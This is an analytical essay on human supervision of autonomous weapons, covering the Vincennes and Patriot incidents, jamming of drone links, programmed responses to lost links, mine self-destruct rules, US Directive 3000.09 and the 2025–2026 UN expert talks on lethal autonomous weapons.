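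The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. A crew member selected the airliner on his equipment but left its identification-code reader pointed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. He apparently picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground and reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter. Shortly before the launch, the captain heard that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, displays and weapons, showed the aircraft climbing throughout.

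The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that the Aegis data were accurate, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on them alone. It attributed the crew's false reports to stress, fixation on the task and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they expect. Crew members misread the system or heard the misreadings of others, and nothing in the findings suggests that they doubted it.

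Kahn and colleagues go further than Boulanin and colleagues, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Their account conflicts with that of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote in endorsing the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew had to make that judgement. He also suggested that the large displays show directly whether a contact was climbing or descending.

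The captain decided to fire, so this was not a case of an autonomous attack escaping its supervisors either. It matters for supervision because he misjudged the situation despite having accurate data and about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That was eleven times the total time available in the invented example. The captain of a nearby warship, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

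*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military acquires systems and develops software contributed to both the Vincennes and Patriot accidents. If so, better operators alone would not have removed the danger.

### Jamming and missing abort commands

An alert operator with enough time still needs a way to communicate with the weapon. A remote link carries pictures one way and commands the other, and an enemy may disrupt either. An operator who loses the pictures can still deactivate the weapon but has little basis for deciding to do so. Losing the command channel is worse, because the operator may see civilians arrive and be unable to stop the attack.

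Heavy jamming in the war in Ukraine routinely cuts the link between pilots and their drones, so both sides have fitted some attack drones with software for the final approach. The pilot chooses a target over the video link, the software locks on to its image, and the drone can steer itself to impact if the link fails. Since a person has chosen the specific target, such a drone is closer to a fire-and-forget missile than to an autonomous weapon that searches for its own target.

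While commands still get through, the pilot may be able to break off the dive, if the design allows it. Once jamming has cut the command channel, nobody can, and engineers added the software for exactly this situation. The same feature that lets the drone hit a tank despite jamming also carries it into an ambulance that pulls up beside the tank. If software also chose the target after the link had failed, the drone would be an autonomous weapon with no supervisor, like the Kargu drones that UN experts reported in Libya.

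A munition can lose its command channel through jamming, by flying out of range, or when its user switches off the radio to avoid detection. Some weapons, such as mines and many fire-and-forget missiles, have no abort command. If a weapon does have a link, its designers must decide in advance what happens when the link fails.

### When people are too slow or wrong

Supporters of automation can use much of this evidence to argue their own case. People made the fatal errors on the Vincennes even though the machine's data were right, and a tired or frightened supervisor may veto a good decision as easily as a bad one. Against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, insisting on human approval could get the defenders killed. Although Hawley criticizes Patriot, he writes that operators who supervise too closely during such an attack could be overwhelmed, and that a high level of automation is then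 clearly necessary.

Patriot's record in 2003 supports him on this point. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force required its own specific authorisation for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, though luckily no more came.

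But the same war shows that a good success rate against missiles can hide a serious danger to friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in every 20,500. Because there were only nine real missiles to engage, those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, even though it expected future conflicts to be more demanding.

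Lack of time is a good reason to let a machine fire at a ballistic missile, but a much weaker reason to let it fire at everything that resembles a threat. The people who fired on the Tornado thought a missile was coming at them, so waiting would have seemed dangerous. But they had about a minute, and a better picture of the airspace would have given them a reason to use that time.

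## What can replace a human who is able to intervene

When an operator has too little time or no working link to intervene, other precautions have to make up for some of that lost control. Boulanin and colleagues sort controls into three kinds. Users can limit the weapon's targets, how long and over what area it operates, and its effects, and can include fail-safes that shut it down. They can control its surroundings, mainly by using it where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians away. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene.

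Limits on the weapon and its surroundings can protect civilians even when nobody is watching, so they are the obvious candidates to replace supervision. Boulanin and colleagues found that experts who disagree about whether technology could ever replace human judgement in targeting still accept limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings and human supervision as minimum controls. It is harder to determine how far the limits can make up for missing supervision.

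### When nobody needs to watch

A user can sometimes reasonably assume, when activating a weapon, that everything matching its target profile will be a lawful target. According to Boulanin and colleagues, this may hold for objects that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, if their status is reasonably certain not to change while the weapon is active. It doesn't hold for a bridge, which is a military objective only in some circumstances, or for a house used by enemy troops, which loses that status when they stop using it.

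The surroundings must be equally stable, because a commander can rely on a plan for longer in a place with no civilians than in one where they may arrive at any moment. Boulanin and colleagues think unsupervised weapons are currently safe and reliable only in places that the user knows in advance, can predict or can control. The situation must also either be unambiguous, with no friendly forces that the weapon could mistake for the enemy, or give the enemy no chance to use decoys.

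Intercepting missiles over an empty stretch of sea comes close to meeting these conditions, but few land battles do. Boulanin and colleagues therefore expect live supervision to be necessary in most other cases. Users set the weapon's limits before the attack, based on what they believe about the area. The limits do not adjust if those beliefs turn out to be wrong, but a supervisor may notice that something has changed.

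Boulanin and colleagues themselves call people bad supervisors, which is an obvious objection to relying on human supervision. Their answer is to also restrict the weapon's speed, duration and area of operation. An operator who has to watch one road for twenty minutes is more likely to stay alert than one who watches a whole district for two hours. On this view, the limits on the weapon partly serve to make supervision work.

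### Substitutes on the troop carriers' road

In the invented case, a munition is searching a road for troop carriers. Forty minutes into the search, with eighty left, civilians arrive in similar vehicles. Suppose the munition has no link.

Restricting the weapon to objects that are military by nature would not help, because troop carriers already belong to that category and the civilians' vehicles match the same profile. The designers could narrow the profile, for example by requiring a gun turret, but then the weapon would miss carriers without one. A profile based on the emissions of an air defence radar would be much safer here, because a family car doesn't produce them.

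A shorter search protects the civilians better. If the munition searched for only thirty minutes, it would be gone before they came. The commander could still cover the full two hours with four consecutive half-hour searches, checking the road before each launch. The second munition would be searching when the column arrived, but it would have twenty minutes left instead of eighty, and a commander who saw the column would not launch the third. This arrangement uses up to four munitions and needs new information every half hour, but it restores a person's judgement at intervals.

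A smaller search area helps if it separates soldiers from civilians. The munition could search only a military airfield, where families have no reason to drive, but soldiers and civilians share roads. A cap on the number of strikes would make no difference for a single munition, which destroys itself when it hits a target. For a gun or a swarm, a cap would limit how many vehicles the weapon could destroy because of one mistaken assumption.

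Keeping civilians out of the area is even harder. Operators of air defence systems use radar and radio to warn civilian ships and aircraft away while the weapon is active, but the commander in the example has no checkpoints on a road behind enemy lines. Broadcasting a warning would alert the enemy, and people fleeing nearby fighting may not hear it or may have no other way out.

Some existing autonomous weapons have fail-safes that cancel the mission, or deactivate or destroy the weapon, in situations outside its programming. But the situation on the road would not trigger such a fail-safe, because the munition is in the right area at the right time and has detected an object with the right shape and heat pattern.

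A separate surveillance drone could spot the column, and Boulanin and colleagues count such outside systems as a way to supervise loitering munitions. The drone would show the commander what the munition cannot, but the commander could not intervene without a way to send the munition a command.

Supervision also lets a person decide to hold fire when the law would permit a strike. No limit set in advance can replace that decision. Boulanin and colleagues describe this as room for restraint or mercy. They argue that even a weapon programmed to recognise a white flag would lack a person's ability to adapt to the circumstances. An operator might spare a carrier full of soldiers who are plainly going home, even if no rule covered that case.

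Of these substitutes, only the shorter search reliably reduces the danger on this road, because it limits how long the commander's information has to stay accurate.

### What the weapon does when the link fails

A munition with a communications link poses a different problem, because its designers have to choose what it does when it loses contact. If it aborts, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it continues, nobody can call it off. Designers can also choose from several options between these two.

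| Programmed response to a lost link | Effect of enemy jamming | Effect if civilians arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Abort at once | The attack fails | No strike |
| Circle without striking until contact returns | The attack waits, and fails if fuel runs out | No strike while the link is down |
| Strike only a target that a person has already chosen | The attack on that target continues | Other vehicles are safe, but nobody can divert the strike |
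| Search for five more minutes, then abort | Short jamming fails and long jamming succeeds | The danger lasts up to five minutes |
| Continue the full search | The attack continues | The danger lasts until the search ends |

Under the five-minute rule, a munition that needs four minutes to cross a jammed strip of land would get through and come back under supervision. If it lost contact at minute 30 and never regained it, it would abort at minute 35, before the civilians arrived. If it lost contact at minute 38, it would not abort until minute 43, and the civilians would be in danger for three minutes. Each minute added to the grace period makes the munition harder to defeat by jamming, but also adds a minute in which nobody can stop it. No grace period helps much against an enemy who can jam the whole area for two hours.

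The best response therefore depends on where the weapon is. Continuing to search over empty sea may endanger no civilians, but aborting or circling is much safer over a road that refugees might use. A commander could select the response before each launch, but only if the designers had provided that setting.

Existing law gives designers little reason to make a munition abort whenever it loses contact if it will be used where jamming is heavy. The law requires the safer weapon mainly when that weapon would do the military job about as well, and a munition that kept aborting because of jamming would not. The states that most want a weapon to abort safely may therefore need a rule that applies regardless of how well the alternatives would work.

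The US Department of Defense has adopted part of such a rule in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The original 2012 version prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from choosing new targets after losing contact, which corresponds to the third row of the table. The 2023 revision also requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intends. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

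Neither rule would stop the munition on the road. It was built to choose its own targets, and the commander intended it to search that place for two hours. Under the directive, an operator could halt a strike by a supervised weapon, but not every autonomous weapon has to be supervised. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, still described American policy using these definitions, which distinguish supervised weapons from those that operate with the human "out of the loop". The directive covers design, testing and fielding as well as use in battle, according to the annotated text published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, so it also applies to the engineers who decide what happens when a communications link breaks.

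### The record of self-destructing mines

Mines had automatic safeguards before drones did. A mine can destroy itself after a set time, neutralise itself by becoming inoperable without exploding, or deactivate when an essential part, usually the battery, runs out.

In 1996, an amended protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set limits on how often these mechanisms may fail in anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10 per cent fail to self-destruct and the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail in at most one case in a hundred, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

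These are design requirements, not measurements of how often mines have failed in war. Even on paper, though, a second mechanism adds a lot. A designer who relied on self-destruction alone would have to cut its failure rate to a hundredth of what the protocol allows to reach the same final figure.

They also show that a timer protects no one until it runs out. A mine that will certainly destroy itself on day thirty is still dangerous to anyone who steps on it on day three. In the same way, a reliable two-hour timer would not protect the civilians at minute forty. It would ensure only that the munition was no longer a threat after the search. This benefit is smaller for a drone, which runs out of fuel anyway, than for a mine that can stay in the ground for years. Self-destruction can also injure people underneath, while a neutralised munition leaves explosives for someone to find.

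The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines makes no exception for mines that self-destruct. This is good evidence that many governments did not consider a timer an adequate substitute for control over whom a weapon kills.

The landmine precedent is weaker evidence about weapons that attack vehicles. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty did not ban anti-vehicle mines, and the 1996 protocol on mines regulates them partly through automatic safeguards. The ICRC proposes a similar division for autonomous weapons. It would prohibit those that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restrict the rest.

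### "And/or"

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) spent more than two years revising a single draft. Under the 18 December 2025 version of that draft, *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" ensure that these weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

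Because of the "and/or", a munition with a two-hour timer and no link would satisfy this clause, although nobody could stop it. Other parts of the draft might still rule it out. One would prohibit using a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Others would have states restrict a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of strikes, and confine it to a defined perimeter. The draft therefore relied heavily on limits on the weapon. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but never specified that a person should supervise the weapon during an attack.

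The ICRC wants a binding treaty that requires effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, "or, where necessary," self-destruction or self-neutralization. The words "where necessary" make automatic mechanisms a fallback for when people can't intervene. The ICRC also denies that technical features alone satisfy the duty to take precautions, so a timer on the munition would not excuse a commander who launched it over a road that refugees were likely to use.

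This is the better rule for the troop-carrier case, though "where necessary" leaves room for argument. A military could claim that jamming makes intervention impossible wherever it expects to fight, and so make the fallback its normal practice. In a summary of its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to keep the elements in the experts' draft and add a provision restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. That would rule out bridges and houses as targets, which would reduce the need for supervision but not eliminate it.

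The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched and dozens of states endorsed, called instead for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. These are sensible protections against malfunction, but they do not address the case of the munition over the road, which is not malfunctioning.

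### The experts' final report

On 1 September 2026, three days before the Group adopted its report, the draft still contained the clause on the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. In its statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch listed this ability among the components of human control in paragraph 36 and urged states to retain it.

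The Group adopted the report by consensus on the evening of 4 September, after substantial late changes. Several delegations complained at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice.

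Paragraph 36 seems to have changed in the final hours. That afternoon, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate was still interpreting a subparagraph on mission parameters. A week later, France's delegate listed limits on a system's ability to modify those parameters among the missing elements. None of these delegates mentioned deactivation, so their statements do not show whether the deactivation clause survived.

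The report kept a requirement of control and human judgement. Italy's delegate said people exercise both "directly or indirectly". If the indirect kind includes limits set before launch, a state could argue that a well-chosen timer and search area meet the requirement. The United States praised the same paragraphs as a critical advance. Agreement was probably easier because the wording can cover both a supervised weapon and one that nobody can recall.

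The elements are not binding. The Group recommended that the treaty's Review Conference endorse them without prejudice to the result of future discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

### The decision of November 2026

The Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its content and legal status open. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the convention's 128 parties will continue talking until 2028.

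Support for binding rules was much broader than that outcome suggests. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Halfway through the conference, it counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria had argued in September that more discussion without a negotiating mandate would resolve nothing, and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law.

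Russia considers existing law sufficient. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that there were no convincing arguments for new preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control.

The United States was less opposed to further work but did not accept a treaty. In September, it asked for a multiyear mandate, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. By November, it had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

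Lost links help to explain why agreement is difficult. An army whose munitions abort when jammed is at a disadvantage against an enemy whose munitions continue, so a common rule would be more attractive than unilateral restraint. But a common rule would be hard to verify, because the response to a lost link is a software setting that an army could change shortly before an attack without altering anything an inspector could see from outside. The consensus rule also allows a single state that distrusts the others to keep such a provision out of the instrument.
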